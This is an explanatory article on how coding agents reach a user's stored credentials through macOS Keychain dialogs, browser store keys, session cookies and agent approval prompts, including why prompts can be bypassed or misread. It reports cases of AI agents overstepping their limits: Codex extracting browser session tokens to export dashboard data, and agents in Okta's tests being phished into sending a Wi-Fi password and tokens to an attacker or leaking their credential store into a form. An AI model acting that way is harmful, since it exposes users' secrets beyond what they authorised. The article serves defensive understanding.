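# How Coding Agents Gain Access to Stored Credentials Through Permission Prompts

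## Coding agents, stored credentials and the requests a user sees

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, runs commands, reads files and uses tools on a user's behalf. It often runs on the user's own computer, which also holds passwords, keys and login sessions unrelated to the task. Some of these secrets are protected by a permission prompt, which is any on-screen request for the user to allow an action. Users see two kinds of permission prompt, those from the agent's own program and those from the operating system, the browser or a password manager.

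In an invented example, a user asks an agent to export last quarter's figures from a web dashboard. The agent has no key for the dashboard, but the user has logged in to it in Chrome, so the agent writes and runs a script to reuse that login. A dialog appears on the Mac: "security wants to access key 'Chrome Safe Storage' in your keychain." The user, who requested the figures a minute ago, assumes the dialog is part of the export, types a password and clicks Allow.

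The example uses the wording of a real dialog, *security wants to access key Chrome Safe Storage in your keychain*, which a Mac owner copied into a post on Apple's support forum. The owner suspected that an ordinary desktop application had caused it. The user in the example is probably right about where the dialog came from. But the item it names is a store key, an encryption key that makes the contents of a credential store readable, and it belongs to the whole browser, not to the dashboard.

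### What an agent's commands can reach

The language model inside a coding agent only produces text. A program around the model reads that text, carries out any tool request in it and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the resulting work as reviewing repositories, running commands and interacting with development tools, all of which used to need a person.

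*Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a paper on restricting coding agents, sorts the effects of their tools into reading files, writing files and executing shell commands. Execution is the broadest category because an unrestricted command can read secrets, use the network, rewrite a project's version history or install software, all with the user's privileges.

Operating systems grant those privileges according to the account a process belongs to, whether a person typed the command or a model composed it. On Windows, Microsoft's *Access tokens* explains, a successful logon produces an object that records the user's identity and privileges, and every process that runs on the user's behalf has a copy. On Linux, according to the manual page *credentials(7)*, a child process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs. So if the user opens a terminal, the terminal starts the agent, the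 agent starts a shell, and the shell starts a script, the script still runs as the user. By default, it can open any file the user can.

*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) explains that a coding agent on a personal laptop has the same access permissions as its user, so it could read and use secrets and login credentials. The paper compares this with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent whose users deliberately give it email passwords or card numbers. A coding agent gets much the same access without anyone deliberately giving it credentials.

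An agent that someone has installed on a laptop and left unsandboxed can do roughly what the user can do. A sandbox is an enforced limit on the files, programs and network addresses that an agent's commands can reach. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, OpenAI's agent Codex uses one by default, the programs Codex starts inherit its limits, and the user has to choose full access. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the sandbox is off by default, and even when it is on, commands can by default still read nearly the whole computer, including credential files. Ark, a research prototype described in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), is much stricter. It works on a temporary copy of the project and lets the model run only one fixed test command.

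### Where the credentials lie

A developer's machine stores credentials in several places, which differ mainly in whether a running command must get past any protection to read them.

Very little stops a coding agent from reading credentials stored in plain files. Projects often keep API keys in a file named .env, the command-line tools of cloud providers save access keys in the home directory, and SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote machines, keeps private keys in a folder there. File permissions can stop other accounts from reading these files, but they don't stop a command that runs as the owner.

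Environment variables are named values that a process receives when it starts and normally passes on to the processes it starts. Developers put tokens in them so that tools can log in without the user entering credentials. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent whose environment holds API keys, which every shell command the agent runs can read automatically. The paper calls this ambient authority, meaning that the command has this access because of where it runs, whether or not the task requires it.

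A credential store is software that keeps passwords, keys or session tokens. On a Mac, the operating system's own store is the Keychain. *An introduction to keychains and how they've changed* (hoakley, 2023) explains that the user's main keychain has the same password as the user's account, so it unlocks automatically at login and stays unlocked while the user is logged in. Even then, when an app requests a stored password, macOS first checks whether it trusts that app with that item. Anthropic says Claude Code saves its own API keys and tokens in the Keychain where one is available, and OpenAI has Codex keep its logins in the operating system's credential store.

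Browsers keep saved logins and cookies in ordinary files in the user's profile folder, and the key to the protected parts in the operating system's credential store. Brave tells its users that without its Keychain key, the Brave browser cannot read or write profile data such as stored passwords. Chrome's version of that key is called "Chrome Safe Storage". A request for the key does not prove bad intent, because legitimate software sometimes uses both the files and the key. For example, CodexBar, a small developer tool, lists the cookie files of several browsers and the "Chrome Safe Storage" item among the things it accesses.

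Lastly, a password manager's vault has its own lock and its own access prompts. *Making 1Password accessible to coding agents*, a developer's account of running many agents in parallel, describes fingerprint prompts that appear when one of the agents tries to access something in 1Password.

### Why a session cookie can replace a login

For many purposes, a session cookie is as good as a password, though it looks less like a credential. A website receives each page request separately, and asking for a password every time would be impractical. Instead, the site checks the password once, along with any second factor such as a code from a phone, and then sends the browser a long random value, the session cookie. The browser attaches this cookie to every later request, and the site accepts it as evidence that the user has already logged in. Anyone else who presents the same cookie can usually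 act as the user without needing the password or phone.

*How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords*, a post on a developer's personal blog, explains that an agent working in a browser where the user has already logged in never types a password, because it uses the cookies of the existing sessions. This also works with passkeys, which replace the password with a private key on the user's device and require a fingerprint, face scan, PIN or tap at login. An agent can't supply these, so some people complete the passkey login themselves and let the agent reuse the resulting cookies until the session expires.

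Expiry limits how long a cookie is useful, and a site can require fresh confirmation before a payment or password change. But the script in the example probably needs only a live cookie to export figures from a dashboard.

### Who draws the prompt, what it checks, what a refusal does

An agent approval request is a permission prompt that the coding agent's own program displays before the agent acts. In a typical example from Anthropic, Claude Code shows a panel with the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and a choice between yes, yes without asking again, a switch to automatic review, and no. A security dialog is a permission prompt that the operating system, the browser or a password manager displays. The macOS security system, not the app requesting the password, displays the Keychain dialog, according to hoakley.

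The program that displays a permission prompt also controls when it appears. Users can set Codex never to stop for approval, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and Claude Code has a mode that skips nearly all of its own requests. Because these settings belong to the agent's program, they don't switch off the Keychain's dialogs.

The two also check different things. Claude Code checks a command before it runs, mostly by comparing its text with rules the user has set. In automatic mode, a second model classifies the command as safe or unsafe. Either way, the check applies to the command itself and not to what it does while running, so a user who approves `npm test` also approves whatever the tests do. Anthropic warns that a rule against reading a certain file won't stop a Python script from opening that file.

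The Keychain check happens later, when the command is already running and one program requests one item. macOS checks whether the keychain is locked and whether the program is trusted with that item, using the item's access rules and a program name that may not be the agent's. macOS never receives the user's original instruction, so the check can't take it into account.

Refusing an agent approval request also has a different effect from refusing a security dialog. If the user refuses an approval request, the command never starts. In Claude Code, a no without a comment in the main conversation also ends the agent's turn, whereas a comment is sent to the model as the reason for the refusal, and the model continues the task by other means. Refusing a security dialog only withholds the secret. According to Apple's *Allow apps to access your keychain*, Deny prevents the app from retrieving the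 password, and the user then has to enter it by hand. The command has already carried out any earlier steps when the dialog appears, and after a refusal it may continue without the secret or fail. The agent receives the output and may well try another approach.

### Approving a command is not releasing a secret

In the dashboard example, the user may have made two decisions, first whether the agent could run its script and then whether the requesting process, meaning the running program that asks for the secret, could have Chrome's key. Approving the script did not settle the second decision, though a user who had read the script might feel that it did. The user had approved a piece of text, which may not have made clear that the script would need the key to the browser's stored data.

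A user can also face either decision without the other. Most commands that a user approves don't access a credential store, so no security dialog follows. A command that reads a token from a plain file won't produce one either, because it doesn't use the Keychain. A security dialog can also appear without a request from the agent, because the user has turned those requests off or has already approved commands of that form. It can also appear on a machine with no agent. In the Bugzilla report *It's not obvious for the user how to respond*, a participant expects a user who imports Chrome's data into Firefox to get a Keychain prompt, possibly two.

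Sometimes neither prompt appears. By default, Claude Code runs a built-in set of commands that it treats as read-only without asking, including `cat`, which prints a file. If the file is a .env containing API keys and the user has set no rule against reading it, the keys enter the model's context. Anthropic points out that whatever the agent reads is sent to the company that hosts the model. The number of prompts therefore doesn't measure how many secrets an agent has accessed.

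The scope of an approval is which secrets it covers, who or what can receive them, how they can be used and for how long. A standing grant is an approval that also covers later requests.

Both kinds of prompt let users grant permission beyond the current request, an easy option to click because it means fewer interruptions. Clicking Always Allow in the Keychain dialog lets the app retrieve that password in the future without another prompt. Apple labels the one-time option Allow Once, though the dialog in the forum post just had Allow. In Claude Code, choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository, while permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session.

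Approving one kind of prompt doesn't approve the other. A user who tells the agent to stop asking about its export script can still get the Keychain dialog when the script runs. Clicking Always Allow in that dialog doesn't change which commands the agent must ask to run, but the next time the same program requests the same key, macOS can release it without a dialog.

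## How an agent's command brings up a security dialog, and whom the dialog names

Casa, a bitcoin security company, describes a real case similar to the invented dashboard export. An employee who was not an engineer asked Codex to export data from an internal web dashboard that Codex had no access to. Codex began finding every browser profile on the machine, opening the cookie databases and extracting session tokens, so that it could log in as the employee through a browser without a window. The employee noticed and stopped it before any sensitive data left the machine. Casa's monitoring software also raised an alert.

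Casa's account mentions no Keychain dialog, and a program can open Chrome's cookie files without one. But to decrypt the cookies, the program needs the "Chrome Safe Storage" item, and macOS checks whether the program may access it.

### How macOS decides whether to ask

Each protected item in the login keychain has an access control list, which records the programs that macOS trusts with that item. Apple's *Access Control Lists* explains that each entry lists certain operations, such as signing a document with a private key, and the apps that may perform them.

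When the agent's script starts a program that requests Chrome's key, macOS looks for an entry that covers the operation. If there is none, macOS refuses without showing anything, and the program has to try something else or inform the user itself. If there is an entry and the program is on its list, macOS releases the key, also without showing anything. The user gets a dialog only if the entry exists and the program isn't on its list.

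Developers can write this list. If they don't, macOS uses the default list that Apple's *SecAccessCreate(_:_:_:)* describes. Under this default, every app can use the item to encrypt data, but only the app that created it can decrypt, sign or export keys with it. No app can change the list without the user's permission.

This is why Chrome, which created the item, can start without a dialog, while the export script can't get the same key without one. The list also doesn't distinguish a script that needs one cookie from a script that collects every saved password.

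A locked keychain also brings up a dialog, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *When should you provide a keychain or admin password?*. Most users rarely see this dialog because their main keychain stays unlocked while they are logged in.

Sometimes macOS can't show a dialog. In a post about running Claude Code on a Mac over SSH, the blogger oldeucryptoboi explains that Claude Code can report "Not logged in" right after a successful login, because the Keychain returns an error when there is no desktop to show the dialog on. The blogger attributes this to the Keychain item's access control list. A locked keychain could have the same effect, since macOS couldn't show a password prompt either. In both cases the agent's request fails even though nobody has refused it.

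macOS also has a newer keychain, which works differently. Apple's *TN3137*, a technical note, calls it the data protection keychain. It uses access groups instead of access control lists. An app's code signature declares which groups the app belongs to, and only apps from the same developer can share items, as Apple's *Keychain data protection* explains. A user therefore can't add an unrelated program by clicking Always Allow. An item can also require a fingerprint, a face scan or a password before macOS releases it.

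Apple recommends the newer keychain to developers and says the older, file-based one is on the road to deprecation. But command-line tools can't easily use the newer one, because macOS looks for the required permission inside an app-like package that such tools normally lack. Developers will probably keep using the older keychain and seeing its dialogs for some time.

### What the dialog shows and what its buttons do

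According to the Eclectic Light Company's 2023 guide, a genuine Keychain dialog shows a locked padlock with a small icon of the requesting app on it, bold text naming the app and the item, and smaller text requesting the keychain's password. It has no user name field. A request for an administrator's password, which may appear when an app runs a privileged helper program, looks similar but has the user name already filled in, gives a general purpose and has only two buttons.

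For most users, the keychain password is the same as their Mac login password. The Mac owner who copied the Chrome dialog into *security wants to access key Chrome Safe Storage in your keychain* thought the two passwords were different, so the dialog's mention of the "login" keychain password apparently didn't help.

Of the dialog's three buttons, only Always Allow changes the item's access control list. It adds the requesting program, so macOS can grant later requests without asking the user. Pressing Return after typing the password has the same effect as clicking Allow, according to Junecloud's *Why is Deliveries asking for access to my keychain?*, a support page for a parcel-tracking app. This default is comparatively safe because a user who presses Return out of habit doesn't give the program ongoing access.

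Users can also edit the list in the Keychain Access app. Apple describes settings for adding individual apps, requiring confirmation, and allowing all applications to access the item. The last setting gives every program on the machine the same access as the program that needs the item.

The dialog has no button for a permanent refusal. In the Vivaldi forum thread *Vivaldi trying to use confidential data form Chrome Safe Storage?*, a user whose browser kept requesting Chrome's key asked why there wasn't one. Another participant confirmed that the dialog came from macOS and wished that Vivaldi would stop requesting the key at every launch. Clicking Always Allow can stop the dialog permanently, but a user who clicks Deny may have to do so again.

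Malware can imitate these dialogs. The Eclectic Light Company advises users to click Deny when in doubt, or to lock the keychain, repeat the action and see whether the keychain unlocks properly. That can expose a fake, but it doesn't help much in the dashboard example, where the dialog is genuine and the user has to judge whether an export should need the browser's key.

### Why the program's name may mean little

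macOS identifies a program by its code signature, a cryptographic seal that ties the program to its developer. Microsoft's *macOS Platform APIs*, a set of notes for an agent project named Entrabot, lists what macOS can check: who signed the program, the developer team, a hash of the exact file, the capabilities the program declares and its identifier. These are good ways to tell one program from another, but they don't reveal who started the program or why.

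In the dashboard example, the Keychain dialog names only the last program in a chain that began with the terminal. That program, which requests the key, is Apple's command-line tool for working with keychains, and it is called "security". A user could easily think that "security wants to access key 'Chrome Safe Storage'" refers to the Mac's own security system. The dialog would show the same name if a backup script or malware had called the tool.

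Language runtimes cause similar confusion. A Python script is a text file that the Python interpreter runs, so the interpreter is the process that makes the request. A user who sees the name "Python" doesn't learn which script is running or that an agent has just written it. Apple's technical note describes a comparable rule for code libraries in the newer keychain, where access depends on the main program that loads the library.

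The Mac owner on Apple's forum had to work out the cause by experiment, and noticed that the dialog didn't reappear after they quit AllMyTube, a video downloader, and restarted. A reply on the forum explained how to change the settings for when a keychain locks itself, which was probably a different problem. Four days after posting, the owner clicked Deny, the dialog went away, and the software kept working as usual.

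The name of the item can be just as unclear, because the app that stores the item chooses the name shown in the dialog. Apple advises developers to pick a name that gives users enough information to decide. "Chrome Safe Storage" does this poorly because it doesn't mention passwords or cookies. Other names don't identify the app. Mailbird, an email program, can bring up a dialog about "Chromium Safe Storage". According to its support page, this can happen if another app that uses the same browser framework was already on the Mac.

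### A Keychain item that raised no dialog

In 2026, the security company Silverfort found a case in which users got no dialog because of the program chosen for an access control list. Silverfort's *Skipping the lock* concerns the Keychain item that holds the tokens Claude Code uses to log in to Anthropic. One of them is a refresh token, which Claude Code can exchange for new access tokens until someone revokes it. The item can also hold tokens for other services the user has connected.

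The fault was in how the item got its access control list. By default, macOS trusts the program that creates an item. Claude Code used the "security" tool to create this one and didn't specify a different list, so macOS recorded "security" as the trusted program. macOS checked the tool's identity correctly, but that check couldn't identify who was using the tool. Any process under the user's account could therefore run "security" and obtain the tokens without a dialog.

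Claude Desktop, also on macOS, avoids this. It keeps its tokens in an encrypted file and stores only the file's key in the Keychain, with the signed Claude app as the only app on the list. When Silverfort tried the same kind of access to Claude Desktop, macOS asked for the password twice. Silverfort therefore blames Claude Code's design rather than a limit of macOS. It recommends that Claude Code create its Keychain item directly and bind the item to its own code signature, as Claude Desktop does.

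Silverfort confirmed the behaviour in Claude Code 2.1.185 and thought it very likely in other versions, though it didn't retest each one. It also tried Anthropic's gateway for organisations, which keeps the main API key off developers' laptops. The login that remained on the laptop was stored in the same Keychain item, still without a dialog. Silverfort sells identity security software, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but Anthropic reviewed the write-up before publication and requested no corrections.

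The two companies disagree about how much this matters. Silverfort reported the behaviour on 25 June 2026, and Anthropic closed the report 19 minutes later as out of scope. Anthropic said it fully trusts processes that run as the same user, so checking individual programs adds no meaningful boundary. After Silverfort asked for a second look, Anthropic kept its classification on 24 July but said it was now tracking a tighter access control list as a hardening improvement. Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* (2026), published six days later, reported that Anthropic still did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability. Silverfort's post gives no date for a fix.

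Anthropic's argument has some force, because malware that already runs as the user has many other options, and on Windows and Linux the same tokens are in a plain file. But it is weaker on a machine where coding agents work. Silverfort points out that hostile editor extensions and install scripts from malicious packages also run as the user, and so do the commands an agent composes. For all of these, a check on the individual program is one of the few points at which the system could still ask the user for permission.

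CodexBar reads Claude Code's Keychain item under its own name, and it describes macOS dialogs appearing when it does. A user who has seen one of those dialogs could reasonably but wrongly conclude that macOS always shows one before a program gets the tokens.

### Why users learn to click Allow

Many unexpected Keychain dialogs are harmless, and allowing access is the right response. For example, Brave changed its browser's certificate and provisioning profile in version 1.18.75, which affected the browser's access to a key it had created. Users who updated got a dialog when they restarted the browser. Brave explained that the browser was requesting only its own key and encouraged users to click Always Allow. This was sensible advice, since the browser couldn't work properly without the key.

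Ordinary updates can have the same effect. According to Microsoft's notes, a new version of a program has a new hash, which may invalidate permissions that macOS recorded for the old one. In *Repeated login Keychain prompts and securityd crash after app upgrade*, a developer describes dialogs that recur after an app upgrade on macOS 26.6 and stop after a clean reinstall. UConn's *Mitigating the Self Service+ Keychain Popup Message* tells users of university Macs that a persistent dialog, seen mainly after the upgrade to macOS 26.1, is a bug and not malicious. In a bug report for WebKit, Safari's browser engine, a participant attributed a dialog from a test browser to the browser's improvised local signature and considered the dialog "essentially by design".

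The usual advice is to grant the program's request. Junecloud tells users of older versions of its app to click Always Allow, and Mailbird calls allowing its request "completely safe". In *Usernoted wants to use your confidential information* (2025), a thread on Apple's support forum, a Mac owner kept clicking Deny, but the dialog kept coming back. The top reply explained that Usernoted was a legitimate Apple service and recommended entering the password and choosing Always Allow.

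Although these answers may all be right about the programs concerned, a user who follows them learns to treat an unexpected Keychain dialog as a fault and clicking Always Allow as the fix. Support pages and forum posts can't show how many users learn this, or how strongly habituation (paying less attention to a warning as it is repeated) affects their next decision.

Some legitimate tools go further and request a browser's key to reuse its cookies. CodexBar uses the cookies to fetch data from the websites of AI services. Its documentation explains how to permanently add CodexBar to the access control list for "Chrome Safe Storage", and says the same steps work for Brave, Edge and Arc. But it warns against giving all applications access to the key. Another tool, agentcookie, makes existing browser sessions available to agents and other programs on a second Mac. It requires the login password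 once, at installation, and is advertised as causing no Keychain prompts afterwards.

Comparing the two names in a dialog helps a little. If Brave requests "Brave Safe Storage", the browser needs its own key. If "security" requests "Chrome Safe Storage", something is using a general tool to get another program's key, which deserves more suspicion. But CodexBar also requests another program's key, and its users may want it to. All these dialogs have the same padlock, password field and buttons, so the user has to know what the names mean.

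Developers also have a reason to avoid the dialogs. Craft Agents, an agent program made by Craft, keeps credentials in its own encrypted file. Craft claims this gives the same level of protection as an operating system's keychain "without interactive prompts". The program derives the encryption key from identifiers of the machine, which ties the file to one computer. This helps if someone copies the file elsewhere, but it doesn't check which program on that computer is requesting the credentials.

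### macOS privacy permissions

macOS has a separate set of permissions for things such as the Desktop folder, the screen and other apps' data. Microsoft's notes describe how they work. The first time a program tries to use one of these resources, macOS shows a dialog. It records the answer under the program's code signature and follows it from then on, until the user changes it in System Settings. An organisation can also approve permissions in advance on the Macs it manages, and then the user gets no dialog even the first time.

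Privacy dialogs may name a different program than a Keychain dialog would. CodexBar starts the command-line programs of several coding agents to fetch usage figures. If one of those programs reads a file on the Desktop, macOS attributes the access to CodexBar, the parent program, and prompts the user to let CodexBar use the folder. macOS then saves the permission for later runs. So one agent task might bring up a Keychain dialog naming a tool at the end of the chain of processes and a privacy dialog naming an app near its beginning, and possibly neither would name the agent.

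Helper programs make the names still harder to interpret. In *Repeated macOS TCC prompt "Allow cursor-vscode to access Xcode*, a user of the code editor Cursor kept getting a dialog about "cursor-vscode", even after clicking Allow. The user traced it to a helper process with the default identifier of Electron, a framework that many desktop apps use, and argued that macOS couldn't reliably tell this helper from those of other Electron apps. This is the user's diagnosis, but it fits how macOS records permissions by a program's identity.

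Even when a dialog names the agent, the user may not know what the request is for. In *Permissions issue with Noteplan3 folder*, a user of the note-taking app NotePlan saw the dialog "'claude' would like to access data from other apps" whenever Claude ran a task that used their notes. The dialog didn't identify the folder or the task. The user asked Claude what it meant, got several answers, and accepted the most believable one.

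The dialog may appear without a task, when nobody has asked an agent to fetch a password. In *1password-cli op command causes "would like to access data from other apps*, subsonic_rumble reported a similar message from 1Password's command-line tool. Another participant saw it when opening Claude Desktop and traced it to a line in the shell's start-up file that loads command completion for 1Password.

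Privacy permissions also don't protect every browser's cookies equally. CodexBar needs Full Disk Access, a broad permission that users grant in System Settings, to read Safari's cookies, but not to read Chrome's or Firefox's cookie files. Only the Keychain key still protects Chrome's cookies.

### Windows and Linux desktops

Agent users see fewer dialogs about stored secrets on Windows and Linux. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* explains that Claude Code keeps its login in a plaintext file on both systems, and on a Mac if the Keychain isn't available. The file that SecretSpec examined also contained tokens for connected services such as Cloudflare. On Linux, only the file's owner has permission to access it, and on Windows the file inherits the protection of the user's profile folder. Neither rule distinguishes Claude Code from another agent's script running under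 the same account, so the script can read the file without bringing up a dialog.

Silverfort sees one advantage in the plain file because security software can already watch for programs that open such files. It argues that on a Mac, defenders instead have to watch the process that makes the Keychain request. Such monitoring helps a company that has the software, as it did at Casa, but it gives the user no chance to refuse access beforehand.

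Both systems also have protected stores, but these mostly check which user account a request comes from, not which program. Windows can encrypt a secret under the user's logon, and by default any program in that user's session can have Windows decrypt it without a dialog. Since 2024, Chrome on Windows has used a stricter check, in which a privileged service verifies that the program requesting the key is Chrome. If the check fails, the program gets an error and the user sees no dialog.

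On Linux desktops that use GNOME's keyring, the keyring normally unlocks when the user logs in. After that, programs in the session can generally read its items without a dialog. If the keyring is locked, a dialog asks the user for its password, but entering it generally unlocks the keyring for every program in the session, not just one. The file-based Mac keychain shows more dialogs than these systems do, which gives the user more chances to refuse access but also more chances to misread a dialog.

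### The browser's own dialogs

An agent doesn't need the browser's key if it can work through the browser. *Codex for Chrome* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an extension that lets Codex act with the user's full Chrome identity, including cookies and passwords that Chrome fills in. Chrome decrypts these itself, as usual, so no unfamiliar program requests the key and triggers a Keychain dialog. The newsletter aicentral adds that the extension gives Codex access to several tabs at once and to DevTools, Chrome's built-in tools for inspecting pages.

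According to Vaughan, Codex needs approval each time it looks at the browser history and offers no "always allow" option, because a history can reveal internal addresses and search terms. This is an agent approval request that depends on Codex's program, not a dialog that Chrome displays.

Chrome's own permission dialogs mostly concern websites. For example, Chrome requires the user's approval before a website can connect to a program on the same computer. Beyond Identity's login page needs this connection to reach an authenticator app, so the company tells users to click Allow. The dialog identifies the website, but the website's address doesn't show whether an agent opened the page.

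Remote debugging matters more for coding agents because it lets a separate program inspect and control Chrome, including pages where the user has already logged in. Developers have good reasons to allow this, such as having an agent debug a page behind a login. In recent versions of Chrome, the user can switch on remote debugging for a running session, and Chrome then prompts the user for consent when a program tries to connect.

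Chrome's consent dialog can't show a verified identity for the connecting program, as macOS can for a Keychain request, because the program reaches Chrome over a local connection that doesn't carry a code signature. The user has to infer from the timing which program is connecting. Because Chrome already has its own key, a user who consents sees no Keychain dialog afterwards, even if the agent uses the same login that the script in the dashboard example was trying to get.

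Chrome's older start-up option for remote debugging needed no such consent. Since 2025, Chrome has ignored it for the user's normal profile, though it still works with a separate one. That profile starts without the user's existing logins, so an agent using it can access only what someone logs in to there.

The table compares these checks for a program that runs under the user's own account.

| Platform and check | What brings up a dialog | Name the user sees | When no dialog appears |
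|---|---|---|---|
| macOS, file-based keychain | A program outside the item's access control list requests the item, or the keychain is locked | The requesting program, such as "security", and the item | The program is on the list, the item is open to all applications, or no entry covers the operation and macOS refuses |
| macOS, privacy permissions | A program first uses a protected folder, another app's data or a similar resource | Often the parent app or a helper | macOS has already recorded an answer, or an organisation has approved access in advance |
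| Windows, files and secrets under the user's logon | Usually nothing | None | Any program of the same user can normally read them |
| Linux, plain files and GNOME's keyring | The keyring is locked | The keyring | The secret is in a plain file, or the keyring is already unlocked |
| Chrome, local network access | A website tries to connect to a program on the computer | The website | The user has already allowed the website |
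| Chrome, remote debugging | A program tries to connect to a running session | No verified program name | The agent works through an installed extension or a separate profile |

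## What a single approval can unlock

When the user in the dashboard example clicks Allow, macOS gives the requesting process a short random value. The user only wanted figures from one website, but this value makes all of Chrome's saved passwords and cookies readable. In another case, clicking Allow in the same kind of dialog could release only a single Wi-Fi password.

How much an approval unlocks depends on which secrets it covers, who receives them, how long it lasts, and whether the recipient gets the secret itself or only the use of it. The last factor often matters most, because a program that has a copy of a secret can keep it or send it elsewhere. If the program instead relies on other software to use the secret, it has to make a new request each time, and the user can then refuse.

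The table applies these questions to five approvals on a Mac.

| Approval | Which secrets | Who receives them | For how long | Handed over or only used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Keychain item, Allow | That item | The requesting process | One retrieval, but a copy has no time limit | Usually handed over |
| The same item, Always Allow | That item | Any process that can run the approved program | Until someone changes the item's access control list | Usually handed over |
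| A browser's store key | All saved passwords and cookies | The requesting process | As long as the browser keeps the same key, even if the user withdraws permission | Handed over |
| 1Password's command-line session | Whatever one account can open | Commands in one terminal session | Until ten idle minutes, twelve hours or a lock | Handed over item by item, on request |
| A vault key in the Mac's security hardware | The vault | The password manager's own app | Until the vault locks | Only used |

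### One Keychain item, once or always

An approval for one Keychain item doesn't open the others. Brave tells users that allowing access to "Brave Safe Storage" gives the browser no access to other sensitive information in the Keychain. The newer data protection keychain also separates items through encryption, because each item's secret value has its own key, according to Apple.

Clicking Allow permits a single retrieval, but the program usually receives the password itself and can keep it. A copied Wi-Fi password works until someone changes it on the network. Private keys can be an exception, because macOS can sign a document with a key and return only the signature.

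Always Allow removes the time limit and can also let more recipients get the password, because it approves a program rather than a task. If the program is a general tool such as "security", a grant made for Monday's export also works for an unrelated script that uses the tool on Friday. If the user changes the stored password, the program can normally read the new one too. The user may well forget the grant because no further dialogs appear.

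A test published by the identity company Okta on 28 April 2026 shows how an old approval can later expose a credential. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) describe prompting an OpenClaw agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, to act as an IT helpdesk administrator. The Mac's user had previously chosen "always allow" for certain Keychain items, so the agent was able to retrieve a Wi-Fi password, which it sent to an attacker through a bot on the messaging service Telegram.

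The secret was minor, but it reached someone the user had never approved. macOS had checked which program could read the password, but it cannot control what a program does with a password after reading it.

Okta sells identity products, and the article advertises one for managing AI agents. Kirk and Daly don't report the number of attempts or the success rate, and in some of their other tests, agents built on Claude refused to expose credentials. So the test shows that such a leak can happen, but not how often. But with the standing grant in place, macOS would have released the password to any agent that used the approved program, whatever model it ran on.

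In another Okta test, an agent sent the refresh token for a test Gmail account over Telegram when asked, then immediately advised its user to revoke the token. In a separate test, an agent running on dolphin-mistral:7b, a model without the usual safety restrictions, only had to fill in an inquiry form on a fictional pie business's website. It entered its whole credential store in the email field, including passwords, an API key and a GitHub token, although nobody was trying to obtain them.

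### Why a store key reaches further than a password

A password normally opens one account, and the website can still block someone who has it by requiring a code from a phone or limiting repeated attempts. It can also warn the owner about a new device. A store key decrypts a file, and a program that has both the key and a copy of the file can do this without contacting the browser or any website, so neither can block it.

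The Keychain item that makes this possible is tiny. Brave describes its own as a random 128-bit (16-byte) password created when the user first installed the browser. The browser derives the encryption key from this password, according to source code from Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Chrome, Edge and Brave are based. Any other program that has the password can derive the same key.

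Losing the key also shows how much depends on it. According to text/plain's *Local Data Encryption in Chromium* (2020), a browser engineer's blog post, a user whose browser can't recover the key has to log in to every website and save every password again, unless the browser's sync feature has a copy. The post describes a bug that sometimes kept Edge on the Mac from getting its key. Edge then offered to wipe the keychain, which would have lost all the data, but ignoring the message and restarting usually solved the problem.

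Withdrawing permission doesn't recover a key that a program has already copied. Suppose the user in the dashboard example clicked Always Allow and later removes "security" from the item's access control list. macOS will show a dialog again the next time the tool requests the key, but a program that kept the key can still decrypt any browser data it copied earlier. Changing the Mac's login password doesn't help either, because it doesn't change the random value stored in the item.

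The key can also decrypt data saved after the user approved the request. If the browser still uses the same key in June, a program that copied it in January can decrypt a June cookie file, provided it can get that file too. Cookies in an old file eventually expire, but saved passwords work until the user changes them.

A thief needs both the key and the browser's files to get much of value, which protects users if the thief gets only one. It protects them much less against an unsandboxed agent on their own computer, because the agent can usually read Chrome's files already.

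Copying a keychain also removes protections that depend on the computer it came from. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in recent Macs, can limit how often someone may guess a password on that Mac. The Eclectic Light Company's *How could someone steal your keychain's secrets?* explains that this limit doesn't apply once an attacker has copied the keychain to another machine, and that the older file-based keychains are among the quicker ones to break by guessing.

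### Which browsers keep the key in the operating system's store

Chrome, Edge and Brave all use the Keychain on a Mac. Chrome protects passwords and cookies with it, and on Linux uses a system wallet, either KWallet or GNOME's (Google, 2024). Chrome 127 added a stricter check on Windows because the older protection didn't stop malicious programs running as the logged-in user.

Brave inherits its protection for passwords and web sessions from Chromium, according to Brave's *Sensitive data storage*. The browsers' Keychain items have English names, which can confuse people who use a Mac in another language. Chromium's developers leave "Chrome Safe Storage" untranslated because the browser uses that name to find its key. If the name were translated, changing the system language could make the data unreadable.

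Microsoft says Edge encrypts passwords, credit card numbers and cookies, but not all browser data. Edge keeps the encryption key in the Keychain on a Mac, under the user's logon protection on Windows, and in GNOME Keyring or KWallet on Linux. Microsoft acknowledges that some or all of the user's processes can access the key on each system, but doesn't consider this a vulnerability because Edge isn't designed to withstand malware on the user's computer. The encryption is meant for situations such as the theft of a laptop without full-disk encryption.

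A coding agent doesn't fit this division well, because the user started it on purpose and may be watching it work. In one of Okta's tests, an OpenClaw agent had opened a separate Chrome profile that wasn't logged in to X, the social network. The agent accepted a suggestion to take the cookies from the logged-in browser and put them into its own. The attempt failed for technical reasons, but it didn't require malware.

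A master password for the browser would help only partly. Microsoft says it shortens the time malware has to get at the passwords, but malware can still read them from memory after the user unlocks them, or record the master password as the user types it. Edge had such a feature, called Custom Primary Password, but Microsoft retired it and gave users until 4 June 2026 to switch to device sign-in, such as Windows Hello. Device sign-in can stop another person at the keyboard from filling in a saved password, but it does little against a program that has the store key, because that program doesn't need Edge to fill in anything.

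### A password manager's command-line session

Standalone password managers usually encrypt their data separately, so approving access to a browser's key doesn't unlock them. 1Password, for example, encrypts a user's data with an account password and a Secret Key, a long random code that belongs to the account. Neither is the browser's store key, so a user who approves "Chrome Safe Storage" but has never let an agent or a command use 1Password hasn't given the agent access to 1Password.

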